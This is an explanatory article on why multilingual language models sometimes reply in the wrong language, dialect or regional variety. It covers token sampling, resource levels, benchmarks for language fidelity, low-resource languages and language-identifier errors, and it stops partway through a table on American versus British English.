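# Language-selection bias in multilingual language models: when and why they favour some languages over the user's own

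## How a reply comes to be in one language or another

Multilingual language models take in and produce text in many languages, usually with a single network. Most people who type a question in Arabic want the answer in Arabic, and they usually get it, but sometimes the whole answer arrives in English without the user asking for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses this Arabic case to introduce the term language confusion, which means unintended output in the wrong language. The expected language is the one the user asked for, or would plainly want given the message. When a model leaves the expected language, the language it switches to is called the fallback language.

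A model can use the wrong language for a whole reply or for a single word. Asked in Japanese for an article on rowing exercise, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote one entirely in English. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, began explaining in Chinese the uses of oil and switched to German partway through a sentence. Cohere's Command R wrote a Korean lesson for primary-school children with the English word "would" in the middle. Marchisio and colleagues collected all three replies. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date, but the procedure that produced those replies is still the ordinary way of generating text.

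### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that all its languages share. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and the reply so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Arabic, English and Chinese tokens are therefore all candidates at every step.

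Two settings affect which token is drawn. The software first divides each logit by a number called the temperature. A low temperature widens the leading token's advantage, and a high one narrows it. Nucleus sampling then keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover a chosen share of the total probability and discards the rest. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which the text so far is "the quick brown", the nucleus covers 75% of the probability, and one of five candidates is the Chinese word for "fox".

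| Next token | Logit | Chance at temperature 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 100% | 66.0% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| dog | 0.20 | 0 | 22.0% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| cube | −0.10 | 0 | 12.1% | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| 狐狸 ("fox") | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| after | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the Chinese word falls outside the nucleus and cannot be sampled. At 1.0, it falls inside and is sampled about one time in six. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can produce a word in the wrong language that has the right meaning and is otherwise a better continuation than "dog".

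A stray token then becomes part of the text the network uses to predict the next token. The Korean lesson returned to Korean immediately after "would", while the Chinese answer about oil continued in German. A few English tokens at the start are probably enough to make a whole reply English, since English text usually continues in English.

This loop has no setting for the reply language. The language of the prompt and instructions such as "Reply in Turkish" affect the scores, but neither removes other languages' tokens from the vocabulary. A standard model also does not consult a stored list of the languages it supports. If asked for one, it generates the list one token at a time, like any other reply. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models for such a list in 20 wordings. Llama 4 Maverick listed from 1 to 183 languages, depending on the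 wording. The researchers then had it write a sentence in each language it had listed and ran the sentences through language-identification software. English was the only language that the model listed and the software confirmed for all 20 wordings.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and so becomes a program that continues documents. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, a French request for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied in French, but with three more story assignments instead of a story. Marchisio and colleagues report that Cohere's pretrained Command R often translates non-English instructions instead of carrying them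 out. Both kinds of response would be natural continuations of the prompt on some web page.

Post-training is the further training, on instructions, preferences or rewards, that turns such a program into an assistant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write model answers and rank the network's attempts, then trained GPT-3 toward the answers people preferred. More than 96% of this data was English. InstructGPT did write the frog story in French, but Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it often produced English even when the instruction was in another language. They did not count how often, and they had picked the frog prompt by hand, so this is only an informal observation. It suggests that the ability to follow instructions carried over to languages that were rare in post-training more reliably than the habit of answering in the user's language, which a model also has to learn.

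### High-resource and low-resource languages

Models often fall back on English, and the usual explanation is the amount of English text. Languages with a lot of digital text available for training are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard scale, which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. It uses the number of Wikipedia pages to measure raw text, and the number of entries in two research catalogues to measure labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task.

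| Class | Name | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
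| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 5 had seven languages. It still had seven after other researchers redrew the classes in 2022, according to *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), which counted the datasets and models for each language on the sharing site Hugging Face. English was an outlier even within that group, so languages such as German and Japanese are much further behind it than the shared label "high-resource" implies. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* put English at nearly half of all web addresses.

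A language's share of the web is only a rough guide to its share of training, because developers adjust the mix. *mT5* (2020), the paper on a Google model for 101 languages, describes a common method, which is to raise each language's quantity of text to a power below one and sample in proportion to the result. With the power at 0.3, the paper's usual setting, a language with a thousand times as much text as another is sampled only about eight times as often. When the researchers raised the power to 0.7, which favours languages with more text, the model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 81.5% to 82.8% in Russian and fell from 75.4% to 70.6% in Swahili.

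### What "language bias" can mean

Suppose someone asks in Arabic about the side effects of a medicine, and the model can search the web. If it replies in English, the bias is in the language of the reply. It might instead reply in good Arabic but write its thinking trace, the reasoning it produces before its final answer, in English or Chinese. Or it might write both in Arabic but rely on the English pages it found and neglect Arabic pages with different advice. This last bias, in how much weight the model gives information because of its language, matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where the model answers using documents fetched and placed in the prompt.

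These biases need not occur together, and they differ in how easily anyone can notice them. Any user sees a reply in the wrong language. A trace in the wrong language is visible only where the product displays traces. Nobody can see unequal weighting from a single answer, since detecting it takes a comparison in which the same content appears in different languages. (Whether a network works in something like English internally, before it produces any token, is a separate question again.)

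Choosing the wrong language is a different problem from performing worse in a language. A model can answer a Swahili question in Swahili and get it wrong, or produce a poor translation in the right language. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore scored language fidelity and translation quality separately in a May 2026 study of 203 languages. They measured fidelity, which they call retention, as the share of replies in the expected language. They measured translation quality by overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 scored highest on quality of the five models, averaging 45.46 when translating into English and 35.44 when translating out of it.

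Models do not always perform best in English. *Imperative Interference* (2026) measured how well four models followed the same instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Three did best in English. The fourth, from Mistral, did worst in English (0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1) and best in Mandarin (0.819), although Mistral is a French company. Some of the differences may not come from language. On one instruction, Claude Haiku scored 0.50 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin, but the Mandarin translation had put a key word in bold. These gaps would remain even if every reply had been in the expected language.

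Mixed language can also be correct. Bilingual people often mix their languages deliberately and naturally, which linguists call code-switching. In "Necesito un backup del server", Spanish is the matrix language because it supplies the grammar, and English supplies two nouns. Hardly anyone who speaks both Korean and English would put "would" into a Korean sentence the way Command R did. Software has trouble telling code-switching from errors. Japanese writers routinely put "AI" in Latin letters, for instance, so Marchisio and colleagues had the word detector for their test set, the Language Confusion Benchmark, ignore capitalised English words. The expected language can also differ from the language of the prompt. An English message that ends "Reply in Turkish" calls for a reply in Turkish, and a user who writes half in Hindi and half in English may want a mixed reply.

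### Earlier history: translation and transfer

Machine translation researchers met this problem years before chatbots became common, in systems that had an explicit signal for the output language. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on many language pairs, with a marker before each source sentence to name the target language. After training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, the network could also translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. Translating between a pair of languages absent from the training data is called zero-shot translation. In this setting, the output is sometimes in the wrong language despite the marker, an error known as off-target translation. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020)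 had a 100-language system translate French sentences into German. It returned one sentence in French, unchanged, and turned another into "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal."

A similar failure occurred in cross-lingual transfer, where researchers train a multilingual model on a task in one language and then test it in others. *mT5* reports that after training on English questions and answers, the model answered a Spanish question with "six years" where the passage had "seis años". It sometimes switched mid-word, starting the Russian for "chloroplast" in Latin letters and finishing it in Cyrillic. The paper attributes this to the lack of non-English answers in this training, which presumably made non-English tokens less and less probable until English became the most likely answer to any question. Adding one part multilingual text to every hundred parts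 task data cut malformed answers by more than 70% in the two smallest versions of the model, where the switching was worst.

Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues (2023), in *mmT5*, used the term "source language hallucination" for output that has the correct meaning but is in the wrong language. When they tested summarisation in languages missing from the task training, mT5 used the right language 7% of the time and their own design 99%. Their design gives each language its own small component, which the operator selects for the target language. This is close to the language switch that standard models lack, but it worked only once they had frozen part of the network during the task training. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, traced the failure to task training that makes the network's internal representations of different languages more alike, which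 improves performance when the output is a label but harms it when the output is text. Researchers have not agreed on a name for the failure, and Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, list "catastrophic forgetting" and "accidental translation" among the other terms.

Output in the wrong language was usually in English, which made the quantity of English data an obvious possible cause. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation on a system whose training data always had English on one side. Over 90 zero-shot directions, 29% of translations came out in a wrong language, and 77% of those were in English, which fits the explanation. The breakdown by resource level fits it less well. Translation between two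 low-resource languages went wrong most often (50.28%), as expected, but translation between two high-resource languages came next (27.16%), ahead of low-to-high (23.18%) and high-to-low (20.78%).

Chen and colleagues then trained on equal amounts of data for each direction to remove the effect of data quantity. Errors were still more frequent in translation between languages that used more similar tokens. On the original unequal data, giving each language its own output tokens reduced the error rate from 29% to 5%.

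## Tests that count wrong-language replies

To count a chatbot's wrong-language replies, researchers have to decide which language each reply should have been in and how much text in another language makes it wrong. Published error rates range from almost zero to 100%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers make these decisions differently.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

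Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere released the Language Confusion Benchmark in 2024. It has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages. Nine use the Latin alphabet (English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian), and six do not (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese). In 2,600 of the prompts, the language of the question implies the language of the reply, so a question in Spanish presumably calls for an answer in Spanish. The other 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for a reply in another language, for instance by ending "Reply in Turkish". The researchers removed prompts that call for code, equations, lists or one-word answers, because software often misidentifies the language of such text.

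To score a reply, a program splits it into lines and runs every line of more than four words through fastText, a free language identifier. Identifiers do badly on single words, so the program uses a cruder check for those. It looks for English dictionary words in the six languages with their own scripts, and for characters from other scripts in the nine languages that use the Latin alphabet. This check can catch an English word in a Korean reply, but it cannot catch a Chinese word in a Korean reply or an English word in a Spanish one.

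A single line or word in the wrong language fails the whole reply. Line-level fidelity (the paper's "line-level pass rate") is the share of replies with every line in the expected language. Word-level fidelity is the share of those replies that also contain no stray word. If 80 of 100 replies have every line right, and 76 of those 80 have no stray word, line-level fidelity is 80% and word-level fidelity is 76/80, or 95%. The benchmark's combined score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 80 × 95 / (80 + 95), or 86.9%.

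The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of its two numbers. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and its one Arabic reply is clean, its word-level fidelity is 100%, but its combined score is only 2%. The combined score differs from the share of clean replies, which is 76% in the first example.

| Model | Lines, language implied | Lines, language stated | Words, language implied | Words, language stated |
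|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% | 97.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 98.9% | 92.4% | 99.7% | 98.1% |

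The word-level columns cover only the six languages in non-Latin scripts. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the change between two Llama versions is still informative. Llama 3 used the expected language less than half the time. Llama 3.1, which Meta released three months later, did so 99% of the time when the prompt implied the language. Meta evidently fixed a severe failure quickly, though Llama 3.1 still failed almost half the time when an English prompt asked for Korean.

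Llama 3's rate of wrong-language replies did not closely follow the amount of text available in each language. Spanish, German and Japanese are all in the top resource class, but when the language was implied, line-level fidelity was 98.3% in Spanish, 31% in German and 10% in Japanese. In Russian, one class lower, it was 77%. The replies that left the expected language mostly went to English, the highest-resource language, which is consistent with the claim that models drift toward languages with more data.

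Scores also depended on how the prompt was written. When the prompt stated a language, GPT-4o's line-level fidelity was above 97% on two sets of ordinary requests but 82.1% on a set of complicated ones, such as a request to extract the statistical methods from a text, write five quiz questions and summarise it, all in Turkish. The complicated prompts were much longer, but the researchers found no clear pattern when they sorted them by length, so they attribute the lower score to complexity. Command R scored 69% when the language was named within the request ("Write an essay in Korean") and about 85% when it was named in a separate sentence.

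*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the benchmark to models that are first given four worked examples. The examples are sometimes in a different language from the one the model must write in.

### Which languages get confused

A pass-or-fail score treats a reply with one German line the same as a reply that wanders through six languages. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a finer measure called language confusion entropy. Software identifies the language of each line or word and works out every language's share of the output, p. The entropy is then

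H = −Σ (1 − p) log p, summed over the expected languages, − Σ p log p, summed over all the others.

If output that should be in Arabic is 90% Arabic and 10% English, H is 0.24 (with natural logarithms). If that 10% is instead split evenly among five wrong languages, H rises to 0.40. If the output is 10% Arabic and 90% English, H is 2.17. Ordinary entropy, which weights every term by p, would be the same in the first and last cases.

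The measure has a flaw when a prompt states the reply language. Chen and colleagues count both the requested language and the language of the instruction as expected, and weight them equally. If an English prompt asks for a reply in Turkish, a reply entirely in English therefore gets the same score as one entirely in Turkish. Across eight models from the original benchmark, entropy still fell as line-level fidelity rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87 on prompts that state the reply language.

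In most of the models, entropy was high for Vietnamese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Japanese, Hindi and Indonesian, and low for French, Spanish, German and Italian. Script cannot be the whole explanation, because Vietnamese and Indonesian use Latin letters, although the paper describes the first group as languages in non-Latin scripts. On the complicated prompts, the pattern partly reversed, and models confused Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Japanese less than the languages in Latin script.

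Chen and colleagues also asked whether models mix up languages that resemble each other. They compared the confusion scores with a dozen measures of similarity between languages. The best match was a measure based on word meanings, which treats two languages as similar if each uses one word for the same pair of ideas, as Spanish uses "dedo" for both finger and toe. The measure based on family trees matched worst by a wide margin. Some of that margin probably comes from the statistic used for the comparison, which becomes enormous when one value is near zero and the other is not. Languages from unrelated families presumably have a family-tree similarity of zero.

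Their most surprising result comes from a different task, in which an attacker's model tries to reconstruct a text from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts in languages with more mT5 pretraining data were more often reconstructed in the wrong language, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for languages that the attacker's model had not trained on. There was little confusion for Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu. This reverses the usual expectation that low-resource languages are the most at risk, but reconstructing a text from an embedding is very different from answering a question. The model could still fall back on a language with more pretraining data. When trained on Arabic embeddings, it often produced English when it tried to reconstruct text in Meadow Mari, a language of Russia that mT5 had never seen.

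### Stray characters in commercial models

In 2024, good commercial models already seldom failed the line check, at least when users simply wrote in their own language, so later tests looked for smaller errors. In *Language Confusion Gate* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had models translate sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, so that a legitimate "iPhone" would not count as an error. They counted a reply as confused if it contained even one Chinese or Japanese character, or one Latin letter, where none belonged.

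They chose this design over the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of the benchmark's prompts call for natural code-switching and its language identifier makes mistakes. Their test would also catch a Chinese word in a Korean reply, which the benchmark's word check does not cover.

| Model | Replies with a stray Chinese or Japanese character | Replies with a stray Latin letter |
|---|---|---|
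| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These percentages are all multiples of about 0.035, which suggests roughly 2,800 replies per model. If so, Gemini's 0.04% is a single reply, and Claude's lead over Gemini in the last column is ten replies against fourteen, too few to rank the two models. Qwen's 5.07% would be about 143 replies, enough to show a real difference. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, so they had little reason to exaggerate Qwen's error rate, although they were also presenting a remedy for the problem.

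Newer or larger models did not reliably give fewer replies with characters from the wrong script. DeepSeek's March 2025 version had about half as many replies with Latin letters as the later v3.1 (0.57%), and the small GPT-5-mini inserted Chinese or Japanese characters less often than GPT-5-Chat (0.04%).

The slips are small. On a poster for the same work, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues show Qwen3-235B writing the Korean for "North Atlantic" with its first two syllables in Chinese characters. Claude Sonnet 4 put the English word "with" into a Hebrew sentence about animals with scales and claws. GPT-5-Chat, translating from Chinese into Thai, left the Chinese word for "processing" untranslated. The researchers attribute part of the problem to token embedding norms, a numerical property of tokens that favours high-resource scripts.

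These rates should not be compared with the 2024 benchmark scores to show a trend. The method counts a reply with one letter from the wrong script the same as a reply entirely in English, and it cannot detect English in a Spanish reply because both languages use Latin letters. All five models are from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

### Rare errors in long replies

A small error rate per token can affect many replies. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being in the wrong language, and errors are independent, the chance that a reply of n tokens contains at least one wrong-language token is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is 1.0% for 100 tokens, 4.9% for 500 and 18.1% for 2,000. The Language Confusion Benchmark stops every reply at 100 tokens, so a model that scores 99% on it might produce wrong-language text in one reply in twenty at 500 tokens.

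*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both word-level and reply-level rates for four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. On average over Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 99.92% of words were acceptable, but only 96.68% of replies were free of errors. The paper calls the first figure the word pass rate, but Marchisio and colleagues use that name for a share of replies, so the numbers from the two papers are not comparable. Neither figure in *TLPO* counts English words as errors. Counting any English word as an error reduced the share of error-free replies to 63.27%. Much of that English was probably legitimate, such as abbreviations, technical terms and section headings, so the treatment of English affects the result more than most differences between models do.

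Wrong-language errors tend to cluster in the same replies. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese replies by Command R, 1,500 tokens in all, and found nine switches to English. At that rate, 0.6% per token, independent errors would affect about 45% of 100-token replies. The nine switches occurred in only five of the 15 replies, or 33%. Fifteen replies are too few to prove much, but one would expect clustering if some prompts and some points in a sentence are more likely to cause a switch.

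Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about all kinds of mistakes in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, arguing that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as a text grows. If language errors behave the same way, doubling a reply's length less than doubles the risk of one. The 4.9% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a model with that average error rate.

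### The estimate of 40 million a day

Mukherjee and colleagues open their May 2026 paper by estimating that ChatGPT answers in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. GPT-4o scores between 96% and 98% on the Language Confusion Benchmark, so they take 2% of the more than two billion queries ChatGPT receives daily. The estimate assumes that the benchmark resembles ChatGPT's traffic, which it does not.

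Over half of the benchmark's prompts are English requests for a reply in another language, and GPT-4o made most of its errors on those. When the prompt only implied the reply language, GPT-4o's line-level fidelity was 98.9%, and in English it was 100%. If half of all queries are in English and the rest are spread evenly over the benchmark's other 14 languages, an error rate of about 1.2% on one billion queries gives 12 million errors, not 40 million. The real mix of languages is unknown, so this example only shows how much the estimate depends on it.

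The language identifier probably marks some correct replies as errors. GPT-4o's lowest score with an implied language was 94%, in Indonesian, and the other strong models also dipped in Indonesian, to between 92% and 97%. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and an identifier that confused the two would produce this pattern. A reply also fails if only one of its lines is in the wrong language, so a reply counted as wrong may be mostly in the right language.

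Other factors push the estimate up. ChatGPT's replies are often longer than 100 tokens, and its users write in many languages that the benchmark leaves out, some of them much harder for models. The estimate also applies an August 2024 model's score to a service that has since changed models. Forty million illustrates how a small percentage becomes a large number at this scale. A real count would need a sample of conversations.

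### Low-resource languages

All 15 languages of the benchmark have a substantial presence on the web. Mukherjee and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba on short tasks in 203 languages. The models wrote stories of four to six sentences, played the teacher in a conversation with a language learner, and translated. All five mostly stayed in the requested language, at fairly similar rates.

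Five models wrote long-form text in 141 languages. A typical prompt asks for an email to a former professor requesting career advice. All five models scored at or near the maximum in class 5, the highest-resource class, and had similar scores in classes 2 to 4. Their scores differed more in the two lowest classes.

| Model | Fidelity in class 0 (14 languages) | Fidelity in class 1 (68 languages) |
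|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 76.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Here the amount of available text does predict which users get replies in the wrong language, at least at the extremes, though Qwen did worse in class 1 than in class 0. But class 0 has only 14 languages, so a model that fails completely in one of them loses about seven points if each language counts equally. GPT-5.4, the best translator of the five, came fourth in class 0. Older and smaller models did far worse there, with 49% for Llama 3.2 1B and 21% for Qwen 2.5 3B.

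On the short tasks, the researchers also told models that they could decline if they were unable to follow the prompt. Typically, more than 94% of responses were still attempts, including many that were wrong.

The researchers used machine translation for prompts in languages other than English. Machine translation is least reliable in these classes, and a garbled prompt could easily get a reply in the wrong language, but their checks suggest that translation errors explain little of the gap. When they translated the class 0 writing prompts back into English, the result overlapped closely with the original, averaging 91.67 on a scale of 0 to 100.

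Fidelity does not measure which language replaced the expected one, but *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) reports this for two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has about 80 million speakers and its own BBC service, while Fongbe has about two million speakers, mostly in Benin, and very little text online. The researchers sent 150 English prompts per language to GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and told them to reply in Hausa or Fongbe. Both models were already old when the study appeared in April 2026.

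GPT-4o Mini's fidelity was 100% in Hausa and 53% in Fongbe, and Gemini's was 89% and 63%. Of the roughly 126 replies that the identifier did not accept as Fongbe, it labelled 32 as English, 24 as Yoruba and 23 as French. Although every prompt was in English, the most common label, English, accounted for only about a quarter of the failures. For Fongbe, the models often fell back on a higher-resource language of the region, such as French, the colonial language of Benin, or Yoruba, a larger neighbouring language, instead of English, which has the most data worldwide.

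Prompt wording made a large difference. With explicit constraints, such as a ban on mixing languages, Fongbe fidelity rose to 88% for GPT-4o Mini and 100% for Gemini. But Gemini's Fongbe replies averaged only 18 words, compared with 119 for GPT-4o Mini, which gave Gemini fewer chances to switch languages. Most of Gemini's replies also fell below the 20 tokens that Adjovi and colleagues required for a valid output.

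### When the identifier is wrong

Both of these studies relied on GlotLID, an identifier that covers about 2,000 languages. Language identifiers are least reliable for the languages where the models differ most. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, then ran eight identifiers on them. The main score was F1, which is high only if an identifier finds most of the text in a language and rarely labels other text as that language. GlotLID scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences in the languages it covers, but 68.6 on the web text. The highest score on the web text was 79.3, from an older identifier that covers fewer of the languages.

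The main reason is the training text, because for most languages beyond the few hundred largest, the only material available in quantity is religious, usually the Bible. An identifier trained on a language only through scripture may not recognise it in a recipe or an email. Tests often use Bible text as well, which can hide the problem. Even the web test may overstate accuracy, since Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find the lines for people to label. Text that none of these identifiers recognised had little chance of being included.

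Large language models do no better than dedicated language identifiers. GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5, but scored only 66.6 against 90.6 on African languages. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes a study of 670 languages with similar results. ChatGPT often misidentified low-resource languages or refused to answer, and it did poorly on Wolof. The same survey reports that CommonLingua, a newer and very small identifier, beats several larger ones on the CommonLID test.

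A chatbot's prose is tidier than most web text, so GlotLID's error rate on replies probably lies between the two extremes. Mukherjee and colleagues checked this by running GlotLID on ten samples from each language, with the correct labels already known. It gave exactly the right label to 90.0% of samples in class 0 and 88.5% in class 1. A model that always replied in the expected language might therefore score only about 90% in class 0, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 89.3%. If GlotLID rejects one in ten replies that are in the right language and never accepts one in the wrong language, Gemini's true fidelity in class 0 is about 99% and GPT-5.4's is about 82%. The gap between the models remains after this correction, but much of the apparent gap between low-resource and high-resource languages may come from GlotLID's errors.

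The identifier can also make the opposite error and accept text in a neighbouring language as the expected one. When GlotLID labels supposed Fongbe replies as Yoruba, the model may have written Yoruba, or poor Fongbe that GlotLID did not recognise, and only a reader of both languages could tell which.

Even native speakers sometimes disagree about which language a line is in. More than one person labelled 67,625 of the lines collected for CommonLID, and 2,137 of those received conflicting labels. In more than half of the conflicts, both labels were for varieties of Arabic, such as Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic.

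## Dialects, closely related languages and English-shaped grammar

An Egyptian who writes to a chatbot in Egyptian Arabic may get an answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in schools, news and official documents. The Language Confusion Benchmark would count that answer as correct because it is in Arabic. It would also accept French sentences that follow English grammar. Detecting these problems requires checking dialect and grammar as well as identifying the language.

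### Dialectal Arabic and Cantonese

All 12 models in the published results had a language fidelity of about 91% on *Palm* (2025), a collection of Arabic instructions. But when the instruction was in a dialect, only 2.2% to 10.6% of replies were in dialect, and about 90% were in Modern Standard Arabic. GPT-4o replied in dialect 8.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.4%. Every dialect score is a multiple of 1/180, which suggests that there were 180 dialectal instructions and that these two models differed by two replies.

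Arabic dialects also differ from each other, with Egyptian and Moroccan about as far apart as Spanish and Romanian. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each reply by multiplying the estimates of two classifiers, one for how dialectal the reply is, from 0 to 1, and one for the probability that it belongs to the right country. A reply rated 0.8 for dialectness and 0.5 for Egypt scores 40%.

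They tested nine models on the Arabic dialects of eight countries. With prompts written in the dialect, almost all scores were below 50%. When an English prompt asked for a dialect by name, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. Scores rose and fell almost exactly with how dialectal the output was, so a model that failed to produce the requested dialect had usually written Modern Standard Arabic, not a neighbouring dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 conversational turns to get ChatGPT to write in Egyptian Arabic.

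All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) included a test of writing in a named dialect. As of May 2026, large commercial models did extremely well on its multiple-choice questions but less well on its other tasks, including the dialect-writing test.

Cantonese speakers face a similar problem with Mandarin, which shares characters and much of its vocabulary with Cantonese but differs in grammar and many everyday words. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes of two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, without saying which result belongs to which. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English 50% of the time, entirely in Mandarin 42%, and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin 7%.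 The other model's figures were 3%, 43% and 42%. At most about 1% of the first model's replies and 12% of the second's were fully in Cantonese. Much of the Mandarin was in the traditional characters that Hong Kong readers would expect, so a check of the script alone would not have distinguished it from Cantonese.

Neither model's developer listed Cantonese as a supported language. One model mostly responded in English or Mandarin, while the other nearly always responded in Chinese, often with some Cantonese.

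### American English as the default

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces the preference for American over British English from training data to finished answers. It uses 1,813 pairs of equivalent American and British terms that differ in spelling or vocabulary.

American forms were more common than British ones in all six pretraining collections, making up 73% to 87% of spellings and 61% to 75% of vocabulary. They were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets, where they made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, mostly used fewer tokens for American forms. GPT-4o's tokenizer used an average of 2.21 tokens for an American vocabulary item and 2.57 for its British counterpart. StableLM 2, a model developed in Britain, split the words exactly as GPT-4 did because its developers had reused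 GPT-4's tokenizer vocabulary.

The researchers next gave ten models pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the regional form. All ten assigned the British version a lower probability. The models came from five families, each with one version from before post-training and one from after, and the gap was larger after post-training in every family.

To classify whole answers, Nayeem and Rafiei built a measure called DiAlign. It takes every sequence of two to five words, g, discards uninformative ones, and looks up how often the rest occur in American and in British books:

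LR(g) = log₂(American frequency / British frequency).

DiAlign weights each value by the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum, with extra weight if the sequence contains one of the listed forms. A phrase four times as common in American books has an LR of 2 and a basic weight of 0.6, so it adds 1.2 to the American total. Phrases more common in British books add to a British total, and DiAlign assigns the label with the larger total. On 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC, it chose the correct country 93% of the time.

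Ten models then wrote 50-word answers to questions from a formal and an informal collection. One prompt asked simply for English and the other for British English. The table covers seven of the models and gives the share of each model's answers that DiAlign labelled American.

| Model | Formal, "English" | Formal, "British English" | Informal, "English" | Informal, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
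| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 45.3% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0% | 51.0% | 75.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7% | 42.3% | 73.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 47.3% | 69.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 40.5% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
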